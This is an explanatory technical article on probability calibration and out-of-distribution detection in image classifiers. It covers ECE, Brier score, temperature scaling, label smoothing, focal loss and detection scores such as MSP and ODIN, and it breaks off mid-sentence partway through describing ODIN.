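# Calibration and out-of-distribution uncertainty in deployed perception models

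## What calibrated confidence and unfamiliar input mean for a vision model

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a probability for that label. Other parts of a system can act on the probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: a car whose obstacle detector has low confidence should rely more on its other sensors, and a diagnostic network with low confidence should pass the case to a doctor. Both uses depend on a reliable probability, and it can be unreliable in two ways. It may not match how often the label is right, which is a failure of calibration. Or the photograph may be unlike the training images, in which case a high probability may be no evidence that the label is right.

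### From pixels to a confidence

Take a small classifier with three classes: car, bicycle and pedestrian. The network passes the pixels of a photograph through many layers of arithmetic and ends up with a vector of numbers, the features, which summarise the image. A last layer turns the features into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

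$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose the logits for one photograph are 3 for car, 1 for bicycle and 0 for pedestrian. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label is "car", the class with the highest probability, and that probability, 0.84, is the confidence.

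### What calibration requires

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 out of 100 labels with confidence 0.8 should be right. The model is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. Nobody can check calibration on a single image. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that one label with confidence 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong, but ten such labels with seven right are perfectly calibrated.

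The definition above is the top-label form: only the winning class has to match. It ignores where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose the model returns 0.6 for car, 0.3 for bicycle and 0.1 for pedestrian on each of 100 photographs, and that 60 of them show cars, 10 bicycles and 30 pedestrians. The label "car" is right 60% of the time, so the model passes. A braking system that reads the pedestrian probability, however, gets 0.1 where the true frequency is 0.3. Full calibration rules this out, because it requires the whole vector to match. Among all images that receive the probability vector $\mathbf{q}$, the share belonging to class $k$ must be $q_k$, for every class:

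$$P(Y = k \mid \mathbf{p}(X) = \mathbf{q}) = q_k .$$

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, also describe an intermediate form, classwise calibration, which checks the probabilities for each class separately.

Full calibration is the more useful property where an unlikely outcome would be harmful, but verifying it takes a lot of data. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of labelled examples needed to tell a fully calibrated model from one that is far from it grows exponentially with the number of classes. According to *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), the check is already infeasible with four or five classes, and image classifiers often have hundreds. Most work therefore measures the top-label form.

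The term "top-label calibration" is used in two ways. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* reserves it for a stricter property than Guo's, in which confidence must match accuracy for each predicted label separately. A model that gives confidence 0.8 to equal numbers of "car" and "bicycle" labels, with 90% of the first and 70% of the second correct, satisfies Guo's definition but not the stricter one. Lane uses both "top-label" and "confidence calibration" for the looser property.

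Calibration is a different property from accuracy. *Calibeating* (2022) describes a place where it rains only on odd days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, and is always right. Another gives 50% every day. Since it rains on half of those days, the second forecaster is just as well calibrated as the first, but its forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) compares two networks on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the slightly more accurate network has a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy.

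Softmax confidence can change without changing the predicted label. Dividing the logits 3, 1 and 0 by two lowers the confidence in "car" from 0.84 to 0.63, but "car" still ranks first. Temperature scaling, the best-known fix for overconfidence, rescales the logits in this way.

### Measuring the gap

A model rarely gives two images exactly the same confidence, so analysts sort the images into bins, for example ten bins of equal width from 0 to 1. For each bin they compute the mean confidence and the accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. This kind of binning is a century old. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between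 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

The diagram has one drawback that matters for reading it. Unless the plot also marks how many images each bin holds, a bin with three images looks as important as a bin with three thousand. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights the bins by size and condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

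where $n$ is the number of images, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Suppose 1,000 images fall into two bins. In one bin are 600 images with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90. The other 400 have mean confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.60. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07 .$$

On average, confidence differs from accuracy by seven percentage points. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so errors in different bins can't cancel. If the 400 images had an accuracy of 0.80 instead, the model would be underconfident on them, and its average confidence over all 1,000 images (0.85) would almost equal its overall accuracy (0.86), but ECE would still be 0.07. Errors inside a single bin can still cancel, though, and ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins, which is one reason researchers later questioned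 how far to trust it. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics.

An older measure needs no bins. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The photograph with probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 scores about 0.04 if it does show a car and about 1.64 if it shows a pedestrian. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible value. For yes-or-no events many authors halve the score, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

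The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The halved version shows why. If an event has true probability $q$ and the forecast is $s$, the expected score is

$$q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2 = (s-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $s = q$. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, is also proper. It is the quantity that training usually minimises in a neural network.

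A proper score depends on more than calibration. In the example of 1,000 images, treat "the label is right" as the event, and suppose every image in the first group has confidence of exactly 0.95 and every image in the second exactly 0.70. The halved Brier score is 0.1555, of which miscalibration accounts for only $0.6 \times 0.05^2 + 0.4 \times 0.10^2 = 0.0055$. Silva Filho and colleagues call the other 0.150 refinement loss, the loss from giving the same confidence to labels that turn out right and labels that turn out wrong. Correcting the two confidences to 0.90 and 0.60 would remove the miscalibration but leave the refinement loss unchanged. The two rain forecasters differ only in refinement, and *Calibeating* gives their scores as 0 and 1/4. A better Brier score is therefore weak evidence of better calibration, so it makes sense to report the Brier score alongside ECE.

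### Images unlike the training data

These definitions describe a model on images from a particular source, which is usually assumed to be the source of the training images. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and it often does not hold in deployment.

Suppose the three-class model learned from daytime photographs of one city's streets. New daytime photographs of the same streets are in-distribution. Photographs from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD), and they can differ in two ways. Under covariate shift, the images look different but the classes keep their meaning. A car photographed in fog, in darkness or with a new camera is still a car. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes this as a change in $P(x)$, the distribution of images, while $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given an image, stays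 fixed. Under semantic shift, the images belong to none of the model's classes, such as a photograph of a deer on the road. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, and one photograph can show both, such as a photograph of a deer at night.

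The distinction matters because the model should respond differently in each case. A driving system should keep recognising cars in fog. None of its labels fits the deer, so it should reject that image or hand it to a person. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions. In medical imaging, for instance, a cautious operator may want the model to refuse any scan that departs from the training data, even one showing a familiar disease.

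Softmax cannot reject an input, because its outputs must sum to one over the known classes. With three classes, the deer therefore receives a confidence of at least one third, and possibly much more. Any positive confidence is too high, since the model's accuracy on deer is zero. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −7, −9 and −10 produce the same top confidence, 0.84, as logits of 3, 1 and 0. An image that scores poorly on every class can thus receive the same confidence as a clear photograph of a car.

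A low confidence score is also ambiguous, because a model can be uncertain for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image, which may be blurred or fit more than one class. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) mapped both kinds pixel by pixel over street scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and for things far from the camera. In one scene where the model failed to pick out the footpath, epistemic uncertainty was high but aleatoric uncertainty was not. *Rethinking Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Active Open-Set Annotation* (2025) gives the example of a dog-or-wolf classifier that is shown a bulldog and an Arctic wolf, both unlike the dogs and wolves it was trained on. Adding such pictures to the training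 set reduces the uncertainty about them, but more training data would not reduce the uncertainty caused by blur in a photograph.

The line between the two is less firm than these examples suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that additional measurements can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty, as a second photograph from closer up might. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the standard division contains contradictions. The division still seems useful as a rough guide to whether more data or a better picture would help.

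Softmax probabilities register ambiguity in an image much better than they register unfamiliarity. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained networks on handwritten digits, including some that could plausibly be read in two ways, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. They measured the spread of the softmax probabilities by their entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. On clothing it took arbitrary values, and the same image could have low entropy in one network and high entropy in another trained on the same data. This may be partly because a network sometimes maps an unfamiliar image to the same region of feature space as familiar ones, which produces ordinary-looking logits.

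*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) reports the same pattern. Softmax-based scores did well at picking out ambiguous images, while methods designed to measure an input's distance from the training data caught OOD images but missed ambiguous ones. A review of brain-imaging models, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), states that softmax outputs fail to distinguish typical cases from ambiguous or OOD ones. The experiments above suggest otherwise, at least for ambiguous images.

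### Origins in weather forecasting

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that scoring systems encouraged forecasters to hedge by announcing whatever would score best instead of what they expected. His score removed that incentive. In his example of ten forecasts, where it rained three times, the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who knew only the overall frequency and announced 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42. Brier also compared forecast with observed frequencies over 85 forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale, which is essentially what post-hoc recalibration does to a classifier.

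DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, supplied much of the theory. They called a forecaster well calibrated if others can take the predictions at face value, and observed that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but useless. To rank calibrated forecasters, they introduced refinement. Roughly, a more refined forecaster puts more of the predictions near 0 and 1. They also proved that the score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part under any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that only the true probabilities optimise.

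Platt brought the problem to machine learning in 1999. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary and outputs a signed distance $f$ from it, which is not a probability. Platt passed this distance through an S-shaped curve,

$$P(y = 1 \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Af + B}},$$

and fitted the two numbers $A$ and $B$ to labelled data while the trained machine stayed as it was. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, later improved the fitting algorithm to avoid numerical difficulties. Neural networks did not seem to need such a correction. As late as 2005, researchers who drew reliability diagrams for shallow networks on two-class problems judged them well calibrated, as *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) recounts.

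## 2017: deep image classifiers are found overconfident, and temperature scaling corrects them

By 2017 that judgement no longer held for the networks in common use. Guo and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100: LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and a 110-layer ResNet, a newer design in which shortcut connections between layers make very deep networks trainable. The ResNet mislabelled 27.8% of the test images, compared with 44.9% for LeNet. But its average confidence was far above its accuracy, while LeNet's was close. With 15 bins, ECE was 16.5% for the ResNet and 4.9% for LeNet.

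The contrast was weaker on CIFAR-10, a similar but easier dataset with ten classes, where LeNet had an ECE of 3.0% and the ResNet 4.6%. The claim that old networks were calibrated and new ones are not therefore depends heavily on CIFAR-100. More generally, nearly every network in the study was miscalibrated to some degree, typically with an ECE of 4% to 10%.

### Design choices that went with overconfidence

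Guo and colleagues varied one factor at a time, mostly in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, to see what had changed since LeNet. They made the network deeper at a fixed width, then wider at a fixed depth of 14 layers. In both cases, classification error tended to fall while ECE rose substantially.

Batch normalisation, which stabilises training by rescaling the signals inside the network, similarly made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated at every learning rate tested. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, but by 2017 many practitioners used little of it because batch normalisation seemed to make it unnecessary. In the 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as the penalty grew well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

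Guo and colleagues said they could not claim that any of these choices causes miscalibration. The trend with model size may also be specific to the architectures of the time, so *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined it again on newer ones.

### Why confidence outruns accuracy

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" proposes an explanation based on log loss, the usual training loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. Classification error depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so it can reach zero on the training images while log loss is still positive. Log loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010 when the probability of the true class rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and it reaches zero only at a probability of 1. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by raising confidence on images that the network already labels correctly.

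Once a network classifies every training image correctly, the easiest way to lower its log loss further is to enlarge the logits. Suppose an image has logits 4, 2 and 0, and the network doubles them to 8, 4 and 0. If the first class is correct, log loss falls from 0.14 to 0.02, but if the second is correct, it rises from 2.14 to 4.02. Only the first case occurs in the training set, so doubling always lowers the loss there. On new images with these logits, where the true class is either the first or the second, doubling raises the average loss if the network misclassifies more than about 6% of them.

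Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in the training curves of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, log loss on the test images rose while classification error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting only in its probabilities, so stopping earlier would have improved them but produced more wrong labels.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, or passes through the training data. After epoch 150, test log loss rose entirely because of misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified test images kept falling. The softmax probabilities became more concentrated in both groups, so the network grew more confident in its mistakes as well. The weights of the last layer also grew, as the explanation predicts.

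Overfitting by very large networks doesn't fully explain overconfidence, though. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that logistic regression, a model with one weight per input variable, is overconfident too. With $d$ variables and $n$ training examples, the gap between confidence and accuracy is of the order of $d/n$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. The paper also gives conditions under which related models are underconfident, so overconfidence is common but not universal.

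### Temperature scaling, step by step

If training has made the logits too large, an obvious remedy is to shrink them afterwards. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At $T = 2$, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. As $T$ grows, the probability of every class approaches $1/K$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

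Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so accuracy is unchanged. If $z_a > z_b$ and $T$ is positive, then $z_a/T > z_b/T$. The exponential function preserves that order, and both classes share the same denominator, so $p_a(T) > p_b(T)$.

To choose $T$, the analyst needs labelled images that the network did not train on. The network stays fixed, and the analyst looks for the temperature with the lowest log loss on these images. Write $\beta = 1/T$, let $z_{ik}$ be the logit of class $k$ for image $i$, and let $y_i$ be the true class. The average loss over $n$ images is

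$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i y_i}\right]$$

and its derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\, z_{ik} - z_{i y_i}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the expected logit of the true class under the model's predicted probabilities. The second is the true class's actual logit. At the best temperature, the two are equal on average.

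Suppose 1,000 held-out images all have logits of 4, 2 and 0 in some order. The class with the highest logit is correct for 665 images, the second for 245 and the third for 90. The model's confidence is therefore 87%, but its accuracy is only 66.5%. The true class has an average logit of $0.665 \times 4 + 0.245 \times 2 = 3.15$, whereas the model's probabilities imply an average of 3.70. Raising the temperature lowers the implied average, which reaches 3.15 at $T = 2$. At that temperature, confidence is 66.5%, the same as accuracy.

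The best temperature is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss is convex in $\beta$, so a search can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and that the minimum is unique if the held-out set contains at least one misclassified image. Guo and colleagues found the temperature in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second. But if the held-out set has no errors, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so minimizing it pushes the model toward complete certainty. This can happen by chance when the classifier is very accurate and the held-out set is small. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

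Guo and colleagues chose the temperature by minimizing log loss and used ECE only to score the result. Mukhoti and colleagues later tried temperatures from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, kept the one with the lowest ECE on held-out data, and found that this gave lower calibration error than the log-loss fit. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) instead chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. Log loss has the advantages of being a proper scoring rule and not depending on how the analyst draws the bins.

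Temperature scaling also works on probabilities when the logits are unavailable. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same answer. In the example, taking square roots of the unrounded probabilities and rescaling gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 again. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method in calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it back to the statistician David Cox, who used the two-class version in 1958 to test whether probabilities vary too much or too little.

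### Results on named datasets

Guo and colleagues fitted each correction on held-out images, 5,000 for the CIFAR datasets and 25,000 for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. The other datasets below contain images of 200 bird species, 196 car models, and house numbers cropped from street photographs (SVHN). The error column gives the percentage of test images that the uncorrected network mislabelled, and the remaining columns give ECE, also as a percentage.

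| Dataset | Network | Error | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 15.57 | 3.02 | 0.93 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.21 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.92 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 6.48 | 2.09 | 13.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.83 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
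| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.31 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 2.23 | did not converge |
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 22.54 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 4.34 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| Cars | ResNet-50 | 14.28 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 10.50 |
| SVHN | ResNet-152 | 1.98 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

By adjusting a single number, temperature scaling removed more than nine tenths of the ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100. It had the lowest ECE for 10 of the 15 combinations of image dataset and network and came close in most of the others, although Guo and colleagues wrote that it beat every other method on the image tasks. ECE is an average, so it can be low even when one bin is badly calibrated. On the car photographs, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin was still 20 percentage points after temperature scaling, down from 42, but this measure is unstable when a bin holds few images.

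All these tests used held-out and test images from the same source, so they did not measure whether a fitted temperature still works once the images change.

### What the other corrections can and cannot fix

Platt scaling assumes that an S-shaped curve can describe the distortion in a two-class model's scores. Histogram binning and isotonic regression don't make this assumption. Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into bins and replaces each predicted probability with the observed frequency of the positive class in its bin. Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it chooses the steps from the data and never assigns a lower probability to a higher score.

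Histogram binning and isotonic regression can both repair distortions that no single temperature can, at least with two classes. They are awkward with many classes because the usual approach fits a separate correction for each class against the others and rescales the results to sum to one, which can change the predicted class. On ImageNet, where the held-out set had about 25 images per class, histogram binning raised the ResNet's error from 22.3% to 48.1%. Isotonic regression raised it only to 22.9%, but left an ECE of 4.8%. Histogram binning also gives every prediction in a bin the same probability, so it discards the distinctions the model made within the bin.

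Vector scaling and matrix scaling extend Platt's method to many classes. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, for $2K$ parameters in total. Matrix scaling applies a full linear transformation, $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$, so that the logit of one class can affect the probability of another. It has $K^2 + K$ parameters, or 10,100 for CIFAR-100, which Guo and colleagues fitted on 5,000 images. Matrix scaling overfitted, raising ECE from 16.5% to 25.5% and classification error from 27.8% to 38.8%. Vector scaling performed much better, but its fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so it was almost the same as temperature scaling.

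Guo and colleagues concluded from this that miscalibration in these networks is essentially one-dimensional. They reached that conclusion partly because they measured ECE, which checks only the winning class. In *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019), Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues checked the classes separately in a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, a statistical test at the 1% level no longer rejected top-label calibration but decisively rejected classwise calibration. The probabilities for one class were off in the same direction in every bin, and those for another class were off in the opposite direction, so a single temperature can't correct both.

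Their alternative, Dirichlet calibration, applies matrix scaling to the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the logits, so it suits any classifier that outputs probabilities. To limit overfitting, they penalised the offsets and the entries of $\mathbf{W}$ that link different classes. Across 14 image networks, penalised Dirichlet calibration, penalised matrix scaling and vector scaling all ranked better on average than temperature scaling on both classwise error and log loss. Matrix scaling therefore seems to have failed in 2017 more because of how it was fitted than because of the method itself. However, the gains were often small, and on many networks the fitted Dirichlet correction was close to temperature scaling.

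Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction that is linear in the logits or log-probabilities and never changes a predicted class. A method that treats classes differently must therefore be nonlinear or risk changing predicted classes. For very accurate classifiers, they recommend temperature scaling over the matrix and Dirichlet methods. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), a critical study, still describes it as the most widely deployed post-hoc method for neural networks. Rankings from 2026 compare it with many newer methods.

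### Changing the training instead

Given this mechanism, another approach is to change training so that it no longer rewards extreme confidence. This requires access to the training process, so it doesn't help someone who receives a finished model.

Ordinary training sets the target probability to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing spreads a share $\alpha$ of the target evenly over all $K$ classes, so the true class gets $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and each other class gets $\alpha/K$. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The network matches them when the true logit exceeds the others by about 3.3, and unlike in ordinary training, a larger gap increases the loss. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that label smoothing lowered ECE from 15.0% to 2.4% on CIFAR-100, where temperature scaling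 reached 2.1%, and from 7.1% to 3.5% on ImageNet, where temperature scaling reached 2.2%.

Smoothing also discards information. It pushes the network to treat all wrong classes as equally wrong, so the logits no longer record that one kind of poodle looks more like another poodle than like a fish. Müller and colleagues showed this with distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. On handwritten digits, label smoothing lowered the large network's error from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised the small network's error from 0.74% to 0.91%.

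Label smoothing causes a more serious problem in systems that refuse to answer when confidence is low. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks that differed only in the amount of smoothing. When they allowed at most 1% error among accepted ImageNet predictions, the smoothed models had to reject nearly every image. On a street scene, a smoothed model labelled part of the pavement as road with high confidence, while the ordinary model made the same mistake with much lower confidence. According to their analysis, this happens because smoothing holds down the top logit more when the predicted label is probably right than when it is probably wrong. Right and wrong predictions then become harder to tell apart, even though average confidence can move closer to accuracy. Rescaling each image's logits by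 their overall size at deployment largely undid the damage.

Focal loss keeps the targets but gives less weight to easy images. It multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the true class becomes more probable:

$$-(1 - p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. With $\gamma = 3$ the factor is 0.512 at a probability of 0.2 and only 0.001 at 0.9, so the network gains almost nothing by raising confidence further. Mukhoti and colleagues used $\gamma = 5$ for images with a true-class probability below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ for the rest. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE was 17.5% with ordinary training, 3.4% after temperature scaling, 4.5% with focal loss alone and 2.0% with both. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, focal loss alone reached 1.8%, compared with 5.5% for ordinary training plus temperature scaling.

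Focal loss mostly preserved accuracy, although one network's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.0% to 5.5%. Training fails if $\gamma$ is too large, and focal loss is not a proper scoring rule in general, so minimising it may not produce the true probabilities. Focal loss can also overcorrect for overconfidence. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues found in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021) that a focal-loss network was underconfident on CIFAR-100, and that temperature scaling made its calibration worse.

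Karandikar and colleagues trained networks directly for calibration. ECE itself can't guide training, because a small change in confidence usually leaves an image in the same bin, so training gets no signal about which bin is right. They made the error vary smoothly by letting each image belong partly to several bins, with most weight on the nearest, and added this soft ECE to the usual loss. A second version of the added term rewards low entropy on correct labels and high entropy on wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, focal loss with the second term cut calibration error to 1.6%, from 9.1% for ordinary training, while accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.1%. (They squared the gaps and used bins with equal numbers of images, so these figures are not comparable with those of Guo and colleagues.) The case for retraining was weaker on ImageNet, where the best of their added terms reached 2.3% and lowered accuracy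 by 0.2 points, while temperature scaling brought the ordinary network to 2.2% without lowering accuracy.

A theoretical argument also supports leaving calibration until after training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the loss into calibration and refinement parts and proves, for a form of logistic regression, that the two reach their minima at different strengths of regularisation. It therefore proposes stopping training when refinement is best and correcting calibration afterwards. Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments with deep networks fit this advice. When they stopped ordinary training at the point of lowest held-out ECE, calibration improved but test error was significantly higher.

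## 2017 to 2022: scores that flag images unlike the training data

Recalibration with temperature scaling can lower the classifier's confidence in its label for the deer on the road, but the softmax still has to divide a total probability of one among car, bicycle and pedestrian, none of which is correct. Researchers therefore built detectors that run alongside the classifier and compute an OOD score for each image. If the score crosses a threshold, the system can discard the label or ask a person.

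### The baseline: low confidence as a warning

The simplest score is the confidence itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

A low value marks the image as unusual. The score needs only the model's probabilities.

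These probabilities are misleading if read literally. A classifier of handwritten digits labeled random noise with an average confidence of 91%. But a detector only needs unfamiliar images to score lower than familiar ones. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, which is far too high for images that belong to none of its classes, but a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph still scored higher than a randomly chosen scene 95% of the time. That rate was 91% for a CIFAR-100 network tested on the same scenes, and 85% for the digit classifier tested on printed letters.

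Maximum softmax probability (MSP) also separated correct predictions from wrong ones, with a figure of 93% on CIFAR-10, so a low MSP may mean only that a familiar image is hard to classify.

### AUROC, FPR95 and false alarms

The percentages above are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD image as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. It is convenient for comparing scores because it does not depend on a threshold. A deployed detector needs a threshold, however, and operators usually set it so that most normal images pass. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, so lower is better.

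A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. When MSP on an ImageNet classifier was used to detect photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection, its AUROC was 87.7%, which is "good" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale. Its FPR95 was 55%, so it missed more than half of the unfamiliar images. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would choose because they would reject half of the normal images.

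Neither number takes into account how rare OOD images are. Suppose a camera records one million frames, of which 1,000 are OOD, and the detector has an FPR95 of 55%. At the 95% threshold:

- It accepts 550 of the OOD frames and catches 450.
- It flags 5% of the 999,000 normal frames, which is 49,950 false alarms.
- Of its 50,400 alarms, 450 are right, or 0.9%.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the images is OOD and the FPR95 is $F$, the share of alarms that are right is

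$$\frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)} .$$

On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. On the million frames, even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise 49,950 false alarms while catching all 1,000 OOD frames, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. To cut the false alarms to about 1,000, the threshold would have to accept 99.9% of normal frames, and FPR95 does not measure how many OOD frames the detector would still catch at that threshold.

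Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that AUROC is a poor guide when one group is much larger than the other, so they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on the mix of images, so it helps only if the test set has a realistic mix.

### ODIN: temperature and a nudge to the image

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a method that keeps the softmax score but makes two changes meant to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images.

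ODIN first divides the logits by a very large temperature, often 1,000. This never changes the order of the classes within an image, but it can change how images rank against each other by confidence. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 8 for dog, 6 for cat and 0 for truck, while an unfamiliar image has logits of 5, 2 and 2. At $T = 1$ the dog's confidence is 0.88 and the unfamiliar image's is 0.91, so MSP ranks them in the wrong order. At $T = 10$ the confidences are 0.44 and 0.40, and the order is correct. A high temperature makes the score depend on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 5 for the dog and 3 for the unfamiliar image. At $T = 1$ the score depends mostly on the gap to the closest rival, which is only 2 for the dog, because dogs resemble cats, and 3 for the unfamiliar image.

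ODIN then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

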